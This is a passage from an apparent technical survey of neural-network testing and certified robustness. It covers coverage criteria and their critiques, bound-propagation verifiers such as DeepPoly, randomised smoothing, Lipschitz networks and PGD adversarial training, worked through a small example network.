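- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts how often the tests push a unit below or above its recorded range, as a share of the two possibilities per unit.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the units that the tests push above their range.
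- **Top-k neuron coverage** gives the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
- **Top-k neuron patterns** counts the different combinations of most active units, taken across all layers.

Suppose both units in the example network ranged from 0 to 2 during training, and k is 5, so each section is 0.4 wide. The input (1, 0.5) reaches two of the ten sections, and (1, −0.1) reaches two others, so the second test would increase coverage by this measure. But (1, 0.1) gives h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.9, which are in the same sections as the outputs for (1, −0.1), even though (1, 0.1) is in class A and (1, −0.1) is not. A larger k would separate these two points, but some pairs closer to the boundary would still share sections and differ in class. The top-1 pattern matches the class in this network, but only because the class depends on which of two units is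 larger.

Ma and colleagues tested whether their measures respond to adversarial examples. They measured coverage for the 10,000 MNIST test images, then added 10,000 adversarial versions and measured it again. These are some results for LeNet-4:

| Measure | Original images | With saliency-map attack | With Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
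| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. However, the second test set was twice as large, and the comparison did not control for this. Another 10,000 ordinary digits would also have reached new sections and patterns. With k = 3, LeNet-5 produced 9,684 patterns for the 10,000 original images and about 19,200 to 19,400 for each set of 20,000. Almost every image had its own pattern, so the measure was close to a count of images.

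The Carlini and Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues call arguably the most effective of the four they used, left strong neuron activation coverage unchanged on both LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Adding thousands of adversarial examples to a test set can therefore fail to increase its coverage by this measure.

### Pairs of conditions

None of these measures checks whether a unit has any effect on the next layer. Tests of software for aircraft and other critical systems have to meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If a program acts only when conditions a and b are both true, the tests must show that changing a alone can change the decision, and that changing b alone can too. Running the program once when it acts and once when it doesn't is not enough.

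Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, carried this over to networks by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. Their sign-sign criterion requires, for every pair of a condition unit and a decision unit, two inputs such that:

1. the condition unit's sign changes, from active to inactive or the reverse;
2. every other unit in its layer keeps its sign;
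3. the decision unit's sign changes.

In the example network, with s as the decision, the inputs (1, −0.1) and (0.45, 0.45) satisfy this for the second hidden unit. The first unit is active for both inputs, the second switches from active to inactive, and s goes from −0.2 to 0.9. Sun and colleagues also defined three variants that replace one or both sign changes with a large enough change in value. In the value-sign variant, the hidden units change in value but keep their signs, and the decision changes sign. The pair (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.1), which count the same under neuron coverage, is an example.

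These criteria create many test requirements, since two adjacent layers of 1,000 units each have a million pairs of units. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) made the criteria usable on large models by treating a whole feature map, the output of one convolutional filter, as a single condition or decision. The added detail also did not guarantee that coverage would be better at indicating failures. In one small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower sign-sign coverage.

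### Generating the inputs

Random inputs rarely satisfy such specific requirements. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), also by Sun and colleagues, adapted a software testing technique that alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and reasoning about it symbolically. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains that, for each requirement, the algorithm runs the existing tests and picks the one closest to meeting it. The algorithm then uses symbolic analysis to turn that test into a new one that meets the requirement.

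Suppose the only test is (1, −0.1), and we need a partner input that makes the second unit inactive, keeps the first active and changes the class. With those states fixed, s is x₁ + x₂, and we can find the nearest such input in the max norm with a linear program like the one Bastani and colleagues used. The answer is (0.45, 0.45), at a distance of 0.55. This input increases coverage, and the network classifies it as A. But if we trust the original label only within a distance of 0.3, we don't know whether A is correct.

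Solvers become slow on large networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a heuristic alternative that starts with a gradient attack, then refines the input with more gradient steps and a binary search. The survey also describes concolic testing as limited by its "relatively shallow representation" of what a network does, since the method mostly aims to activate individual units.

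*TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted fuzzing to neural networks. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. TensorFuzz picks an input from its collection, alters it at random and runs the network on it. It then checks the result with an objective function supplied by the tester, which might detect calculations that produce an invalid number. If the input counts as new coverage, the tool adds it to the collection and may alter it again later.

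TensorFuzz treats the network's activations on each input as a point in space. It counts an input as new if an approximate nearest-neighbour search finds no earlier point close to it. In the example network, the input (1, 0.5) gives the point (1.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.1) gives (0.9, 1.1). These points are about 0.85 apart, so TensorFuzz would keep the second input if its distance threshold were below that. With a much smaller threshold it would keep nearly every input, and with one above 0.85 it would again miss the difference between these two.

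The feature-guided method of Wicker and colleagues needs access only to a network's outputs. To decide which pixels to change, it uses SIFT, a standard computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image. The search was fast enough that Wicker and colleagues suggested using it for decisions in real time. They reported many failures in leading networks and said that they had not yet found a safe network.

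## 2017 to 2019: faster proofs from approximate bounds

Tests could not rule out failures in large networks, and exact verifiers worked only when few ReLUs were undecided. From late 2017, several groups gave up completeness to get proofs about larger networks. Their verifiers compute a region guaranteed to contain every output, and return "unknown" if any part of that region has the wrong class.

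### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest such region is a box, which records only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. If a layer's inputs lie within distances r of central values c, its weighted sums lie within r′ of c′, where

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of each range gives the range of its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

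On the square within 0.3 of (1, 0.5), z₁ runs from 0.9 to 2.1 and z₂ from −0.1 to 1.1. So h₁ is at least 0.9, h₂ is at most 1.1, and s is at least −0.2. The proof fails, although the true minimum of s is 0.4. Interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though they depend on the same inputs. But h₁ is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, and h₂ is 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3, so s never reaches −0.2.

A linear bound keeps track of the inputs. When a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, we can use the upper side of Planet's triangle, the line h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For the second unit, this gives h₂ ≤ (11/12)(z₂ + 0.1). The first unit is always active, so h₁ = z₁. Writing everything in terms of the inputs gives

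$$s \ \ge\ (x_1+x_2) - \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1-x_2+0.1)\ =\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{120}$$

The right side is lowest at (0.7, 0.2), where it is 0.35, so the class is A throughout the square. This bound is 0.05 below the true minimum because h₂ is 0.5 at that corner, while the line is at 0.55. If we vary the size of the square, intervals prove class A for distances below 0.25, and the straight line proves it for distances below about 0.417. The true limit is 0.5.

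Planet needed a linear-program solver to compute its bounds. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, replaced the solver with substitutions like the one above. For cases where an undecided ReLU raises the score, their method, Fast-Lin, also bounds the unit from below with a line parallel to the upper one. On small networks, they reported bounds within a factor of two or three of Reluplex's exact distances, computed more than 10,000 times faster. Later in 2018, Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each unit and also handles smooth units such as sigmoids.

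### AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly

Software engineers have used abstract interpretation since the 1970s to reason about all runs of a program at once. It replaces a set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains them and works out what each program step does to the shape. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, applied it to neural networks. Their tool can use boxes, but it works better with zonotopes, shapes that record how values depend on shared sources of variation. For our square, we can write x₁ = 1 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.3e₂, where e₁ and e₂ range from −1 to 1. Then

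$$z_1 = 1.5 + 0.3e_1 + 0.3e_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.5 + 0.3e_1 - 0.3e_2$$

and the shared e₁ shows that the two sums rise together when x₁ rises.

Zonotopes represent the weighted sums exactly, so AI2 loses precision only at the nonlinear steps. At an undecided ReLU, it cuts the zonotope at z = 0, sets the unit's value to 0 on the negative side, and covers both pieces with a new zonotope. Cutting and covering can each add points that the network never produces. AI2 can avoid some of this loss by keeping up to a chosen number of separate zonotopes, which takes longer.

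Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks, using ten images each from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They checked whether a network's classification of an image stays the same when every pixel within δ of full brightness may become brighter by any amount. Ten images and six values of δ gave 60 properties per network. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,800 units, AI2 proved 11 properties using boxes, 43 using single zonotopes and 45 using sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Reluplex, given an hour per property, proved none but disproved some, which AI2 cannot do. AI2 also handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 units, taking at most 1.5 minutes per property on MNIST and an hour on CIFAR-10.

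The brightening regions are much smaller than max-norm balls with the same δ. With the largest δ, 0.085, only 84 of the 784 pixels in one handwritten 8 could change, and they could only become brighter.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences. For 20 images of digits, they measured how far they could move each image in the direction of its gradient-sign attack and still prove that the class stayed the same. The average distance was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 after training on gradient-sign examples, and 0.209 after training against the many-step attack PGD. Each proof covers only the images along a single line, so it rules out the gradient-sign attack at every size up to the bound but does not rule out other attacks.

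Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced AI2's general-purpose cutting and covering with a rule designed for ReLUs. Their tool, DeepZ, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\lambda z \ \le\ h\ \le\ \lambda(z-l), \qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

These are Fast-Lin's lines, and the two methods are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks.

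*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced the next tool, DeepPoly. It keeps the upper line but uses either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z as the lower one, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. It then substitutes back through the layers until only the inputs remain. Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but each substitution would then multiply the number of formulas, and a sum of p undecided units could have 2ᵖ lower bounds. For L layers of n units, bounding one unit takes on the order of n²L operations, so bounding all nL units takes about n³L².

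It also bounds the difference between two scores directly. In Singh and colleagues' worked example, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, but back-substitution shows that the first score is always at least 1 higher than the second.

The results below cover the first 100 test images of each dataset, except those the network misclassified. The last three networks were trained to be provable.

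| Network | Hidden units | Largest change to a pixel | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh units | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

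For the largest network, DeepZ took 133 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 400. The 84 per cent in the third row is for a change of only 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level. Networks trained in the usual way were still very hard to certify against changes large enough to matter.

DeepPoly also accounts for rounding by replacing each coefficient with a small interval that contains its exact value. Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin do not account for rounding.

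Singh and colleagues also proved a property that covers rotations, which take an image outside small norm balls. They took one handwritten 3, let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and then rotated the image by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images contained too many other images for the proof to succeed, so they split the range into 220 slices of half a degree and computed a tight box for each slice from 300 smaller pieces. DeepPoly then proved the property for every slice in a total of about eight minutes. VeriVis could already test every rotation of a single image, but only for simpler rotations that never blend neighbouring pixels.

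### Bounds from duality and from semidefinite programs

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose permitted solutions all give valid bounds on the first. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) took the linear program built from Planet's triangles and, without running a solver, found a good dual solution in one backward pass, much like the pass that computes a gradient.

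For the example network, the pass begins with the weights of h₁ and h₂ in s, which are 1 and −1. An active unit passes its weight back unchanged, an inactive one passes back 0, and an undecided one multiplies it by u/(u − l). The weights become 1 and −11/12, and the undecided unit also subtracts 11/120 from the bound. Passing them through the first layer gives a = (1/12, 23/12), and the bound is

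$$s \ \ge\ a\cdot x - \tfrac{11}{120} - \varepsilon\,\|a\|_1 \ =\ 0.95 - 0.3\times 2\ =\ 0.35$$

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a. Wong and Kolter had thus reached essentially the same bound as Fast-Lin by another route. One pass is cheap, but the method also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which takes many more passes in a deep network.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead limited how fast a score can change anywhere. For a network with one hidden layer, the fastest possible change in s per unit of max-norm distance is at most

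$$\max_{a_j \in \{0,1\},\ t_i\in\{-1,1\}}\ \sum_j v_j\, a_j\,(w_j\cdot t)$$

Here aⱼ says whether unit j is active, wⱼ and vⱼ are its incoming and outgoing weights, and t gives the direction of the change to each input. Trying every combination would take exponential time. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the two-valued variables with vectors and their products with dot products. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time and whose answer is never too low.

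For the example network, the true maximum is 2 and the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This gives s ≥ 1 − 0.3 × 2.41 ≈ 0.28, which is enough to prove class A. The bound does not depend on the input, so one program for each pair of classes covers every test image. The computation needed to solve semidefinite programs grows quickly with network size, and this version worked only with a single hidden layer. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network for which no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise the error above 35 per cent. For Wong and Kolter's convolutional network, the figure was below 6 per cent.

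### The limit of treating units one at a time

Planet's triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u, so no method that replaces each unit separately with a convex shape can do better than the linear program built from triangles. For our square, that program gives 0.35, and more computing power would not close the gap to 0.4.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's bound all fit into one framework. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the framework's tightest linear program exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the distances that faster methods could certify and those at which PGD found adversarial examples. Some of that gap may exist because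 PGD missed closer adversarial examples. But Tjeng and colleagues had already shown, using exact verification on MNIST, that approximate proofs failed on more than a thousand robust images.

The barrier applies only to methods that bound one unit at a time using only its summed input z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues treated each ReLU as a function of all its separate inputs. In the example network, h₂ is then a surface over the square of x₁ and x₂, with heights of 0.5, 1.1, 0 and 0.5 at the corners. The lowest concave surface above it touches it at all four corners, and using that surface as the upper bound gives s ≥ 0.4, the exact minimum. Other methods bound small groups of ReLUs together, and semidefinite programs can also capture relations between units. All of these methods need more computation than bounding each unit with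 a straight line. Splitting undecided units into cases also removes the gap, and later verifiers combined splitting with fast bounds.

### Training networks to be provable

A second way round loose bounds is to change the network. Wong and Kolter's bound is a formula in the network's weights, so training can improve it by gradient descent. For an image of class y, let m_c be the proved lower bound on y's lead over another class c. They minimised

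$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\ne y} e^{-m_c}\Big)$$

This is the usual training loss with each lead replaced by its guaranteed minimum, so it is never lower than the loss under the worst permitted attack. At (1, 0.5), the ordinary loss is 0.31. For changes of up to 0.3, the true worst-case loss is 0.51, the linear bound gives 0.53 and intervals give 0.80. Adversarial training minimises the loss on an example found by an attack, and that loss may be lower than the worst case.

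The four MNIST networks in Tjeng and colleagues' table of exact results came from this kind of training. The ones trained to resist larger changes made many more errors on unaltered digits.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used plain intervals in the same role. Intervals are so loose at first that training on them immediately tends to fail, so they began with the ordinary loss and gradually increased both ε and the weight of the worst-case loss. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, they certified about 92 per cent of test images, and the network classified about 98 per cent of unaltered ones correctly. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255, they certified about 32 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was about 50 per cent, whereas networks trained in the ordinary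 way can exceed 90 per cent.

Surprisingly, the loosest bounds produced better networks than tighter ones. One reason is that training can find weights that avoid the kind of cancellation between h₁ and h₂ that made intervals fail in our example, so that intervals lose little precision. Intervals also take little enough computation to use with large networks, and the interval loss changes more smoothly with the weights than some tighter bounds do. The drawback is that this training rules out other ways of classifying images, including some that are accurate and perhaps robust.

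### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far analyse a network's weights. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) instead added random noise to the input and averaged the network's outputs. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the output of a randomised calculation, and they used the same mathematics to limit the effect of small changes to an image's pixels. This gave them guarantees for an ImageNet network far too large for the verifiers of the time.

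Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that this approach can guarantee for Gaussian noise. Given any classifier f, they defined a smoothed classifier g that returns the class f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta\sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f answers A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the whole cloud of copies. The worst possible f for the defender is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because that arrangement loses as many A answers as possible for a given shift. In that case the share of A answers falls to

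$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half, so g still answers A, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ <\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If we smooth the example network with σ = 0.25, about 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies of (1, 0.5) land in class A. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so the radius is about 0.5. That is also the true distance to class B, because the boundary near this point is the straight line x₂ = 0.

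Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit in its place. Each certificate had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. With 100,000 copies, the example network's certified radius would be about 0.49. Even if the network assigned every copy to the same class, the radius could not exceed about 3.8σ, so large radii require a lot of noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

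The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network f may be as fragile as before, and using g requires classifying many noisy copies of each input. Certifying a single ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took almost two minutes.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. The smoothed classifier g correctly classified 67 per cent of unaltered images at the noise level used for radius 0.5, and 44 per cent at the level used for radius 3. No earlier method had given useful guarantees at this scale. But an ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by half a grey level would exceed a radius of 0.5.

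### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best ImageNet results later came from removing the noise before classifying the image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with an existing diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from Cohen's 49 per cent to 71 per cent without training a new network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion still leads on ImageNet. Its own method is 9 to 12 times faster but certifies fewer images there.

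*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at radius 1.5. It presents these as the best results among the methods it compares, but Carlini and colleagues had already reported about 38 per cent for the ImageNet setting. It also reports 8.52 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius with Cohen's formula would require a share p so close to 1 that no feasible number of samples could establish it, so the figure must rest on a different kind of certificate.

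Other researchers returned to Lipschitz constants, the basis of the 2013 certificates, and designed networks whose constants are small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so each layer, and therefore the whole network, has a constant of at most 1. They also proved that a convolution with one filter per channel preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, so they replaced convolutions with shifts.

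Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. They report that accuracy kept improving, and that certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. Their certificates involve no sampling, so they hold with certainty and need only one run of the network.

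Progress has been slower in the max norm. Like other recent work, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network and tests it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2 grey levels, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reached about 63 per cent certified accuracy and 80 per cent ordinary accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves on such results by training a provable network to imitate one trained against attacks. Its gains are about as large as those of the best earlier ideas.

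For changes of up to 8 grey levels, the same paper describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) certified about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of that size, compared with about 32 per cent for Gowal and colleagues four years earlier. Their network classified only about 55 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

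## 2018 to 2026: what became of the early tests

Coverage-guided testing assumes that tests with high coverage exercise more of a network's behaviour and so make undetected bugs less likely, as Huang and colleagues stated in their 2018 survey. From 2019 several groups checked this assumption, and their results mostly went against it. Attacks have proved more reliable as tests, but only after researchers broke a long series of defences that had withstood weak attacks.

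### Coverage and failures

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) observed in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that a tester can still find new corner cases after activating every unit, as in the example network.

Finer coverage measures, such as DeepGauge's, divide the space of activations into many small regions. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported preliminary experiments in which adversarial examples were spread all through this space, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial inputs will therefore find them whether or not it raises coverage. Li and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had credited coverage with failures that the adversarial search had found. DeepXplore's own results fit this suspicion, since the tool found more disagreements between networks with its coverage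 term switched off.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added coverage to existing attacks in adjustable amounts. Their version of the Carlini and Wagner attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \alpha\, L(h(x+\delta), y) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

Here h is the network and L is the attack's loss. The last term measures how unequal the activations in each chosen layer are, and λ sets the term's weight. Reducing the term activates units that would otherwise stay inactive. They modified PGD in the same way.

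They used six networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and two that predict steering angles. By varying the attack, the layer and λ, they made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They measured how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of a test set: how many of its images fool the network, how natural the images look by two standard measures, and how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

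| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with failures came from the same ten-layer MNIST network under the same attack. The corresponding correlations were weakly negative for a similar five-layer network.

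The claim in the paper's abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects is too strong, because most of the average correlations with failures were close to zero. The design also favours a negative result, because raising λ gives the attack's own loss less weight. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent as λ rose from 0 to 100,000, but it would probably have fallen whatever the extra term measured. The experiment is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to compare existing test sets.

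Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 digits that a network classified correctly, 30 from each class, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then labelled 45 per cent of the altered digits as 8. Eights tend to activate more of this network's units than other digits do, so making a digit look like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

They also ran the original DeepXplore and DeepTest code, and found no strong positive correlations for DeepXplore and only one for DeepTest. Many of the generated road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers.

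Other studies reached similar conclusions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) stated theirs in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided tests with gradient attacks. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained networks on inputs from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and found that higher coverage did not bring a matching improvement in quality and that PGD, a gradient attack, was more effective than DeepHunter. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, written by the developers of a tool for measuring coverage, reports that many of the measures are not sensitive to how varied a test set is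 or how well it finds defects.

A better measure of coverage might not help much. High coverage means that the tests used many of the features the network learned in training, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set can achieve this by sharing the training set's biases. For example, if a driving network never learned to recognise cyclists at night, it may have no unit that responds to them, and a test set with no cyclists at night could still reach full coverage.

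### Surprise adequacy and neural coverage

One way to look for such gaps is to compare each test with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed this in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (2019). They reasoned that a good test set should contain inputs that are surprising compared with the training set. One of their measures estimates how likely the test input's activations are, given the activations on the training data. Another divides two distances:

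$$\mathrm{surprise}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_{\mathrm{same}})\|}{\|a(x_{\mathrm{same}}) - a(x_{\mathrm{other}})\|}$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations for x, x_same is the training input nearest to x in the class the network assigns to x, and x_other is the training input nearest to x_same in any other class.

Suppose the example network's training set had only (1, 0.5), in class A, and (1, −0.1), in class B. Their hidden activations are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 1.1), which are 0.85 apart. A test at (1, 0.4) has activations (1.4, 0.6) and a surprise of 0.14/0.85, or about 0.17. A test at (1, 0.1) is closer to the boundary, and its surprise is about 0.67. This measure therefore favours the inputs that are redundant under neuron coverage. It would still miss the night-time cyclist if the cyclist hardly changed the network's activations.

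Surprise has no maximum, so testers cannot use it alone to measure what share of the testing is done. Kim, Feldt and Yoo therefore set a lower and an upper bound, divided the range into buckets, and defined surprise coverage as the share of buckets that contain the surprise value of at least one test.

Yuan and colleagues went the other way in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023). They listed eight requirements for a coverage measure, among them that it should use activations as continuous values, take account of correlations between units, and have no thresholds or other settings to choose. Their measure, neural coverage (NLC), starts from the covariance of each pair of units, which describes how far their outputs vary together. For a layer with m units,

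$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

and the network's score is the sum over its layers.

Adding a test can lower this score, even though the larger set exercises the network at least as much. With tests at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.1), the example network's hidden layer has an NLC of 0.09. Adding (1, 0.2), whose activations lie halfway between those of the other two, reduces the NLC to 0.06.

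Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, made this one of their main objections. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had helped to invent surprise adequacy, so they were criticising a rival. Yuan and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by ignoring any test that did not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the critique's example, a single unit outputs 10, −10, 5 and −5 on four tests. In that order, the method ignores the last two tests and the variance is 100. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the variance is 62.5.

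The effect also appeared with real images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for each of three networks was between 7.5 and 10.4 per cent below the highest. On CIFAR-10 the gap was at most 4.2 per cent. For every network, more than 89 per cent of the total came from the last layer, so the measure mostly reflected that layer, although it was intended to describe all of them.

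Kim and colleagues suggested replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations spread over. The determinant can distinguish patterns of correlation that have the same sum, but it would often be useless in practice. It is 0 whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are tests, or when any unit never changes. It is already 0 for the two tests above. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and would not fix NLC's other faults.

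Kim and colleagues also disputed how Yuan and colleagues had judged the measures, which was to rank several test sets in advance and check which measures agreed with that ranking. The ranking assumed, for instance, that the ordinary test set should score higher than a smaller set of images with adversarial perturbations that did not change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues replied that such images lie closer to class boundaries and may therefore expose faults. They made 101 versions of a CIFAR-10 network, each with a deliberately introduced fault. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faults, and perturbed images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better tests, but it counts against assuming that they are worse.

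Coverage differs from fault-finding, since a test set made up entirely of rare cases might expose many faults but leave ordinary behaviour untested. Kim and colleagues recommend judging a coverage measure by its response to real or deliberately introduced faults, or by whether it helps a test generator find useful failures. Most studies have used only adversarial examples as faults, and there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in networks.

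The evidence so far does not justify treating a high coverage score as a sign that a network is reliable. Coverage may still help a generator vary its tests, and Kim and colleagues did not object to the experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC for this. They also describe Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of input features instead of network activations, as strongly correlated with fault detection. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage in ordinary software does not correlate strongly with how well a test set finds bugs either.

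### Stronger attacks and a shared benchmark

The first adversarially trained networks resisted the one-step attack used in their training, but stronger attacks could still fool them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote training and attack as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

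The attacker chooses the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and training chooses the weights θ that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is then more than ε from the original, Π moves it back to within ε. This attack is close to the iterative one that Kurakin and colleagues had used, but it adds random starting points.

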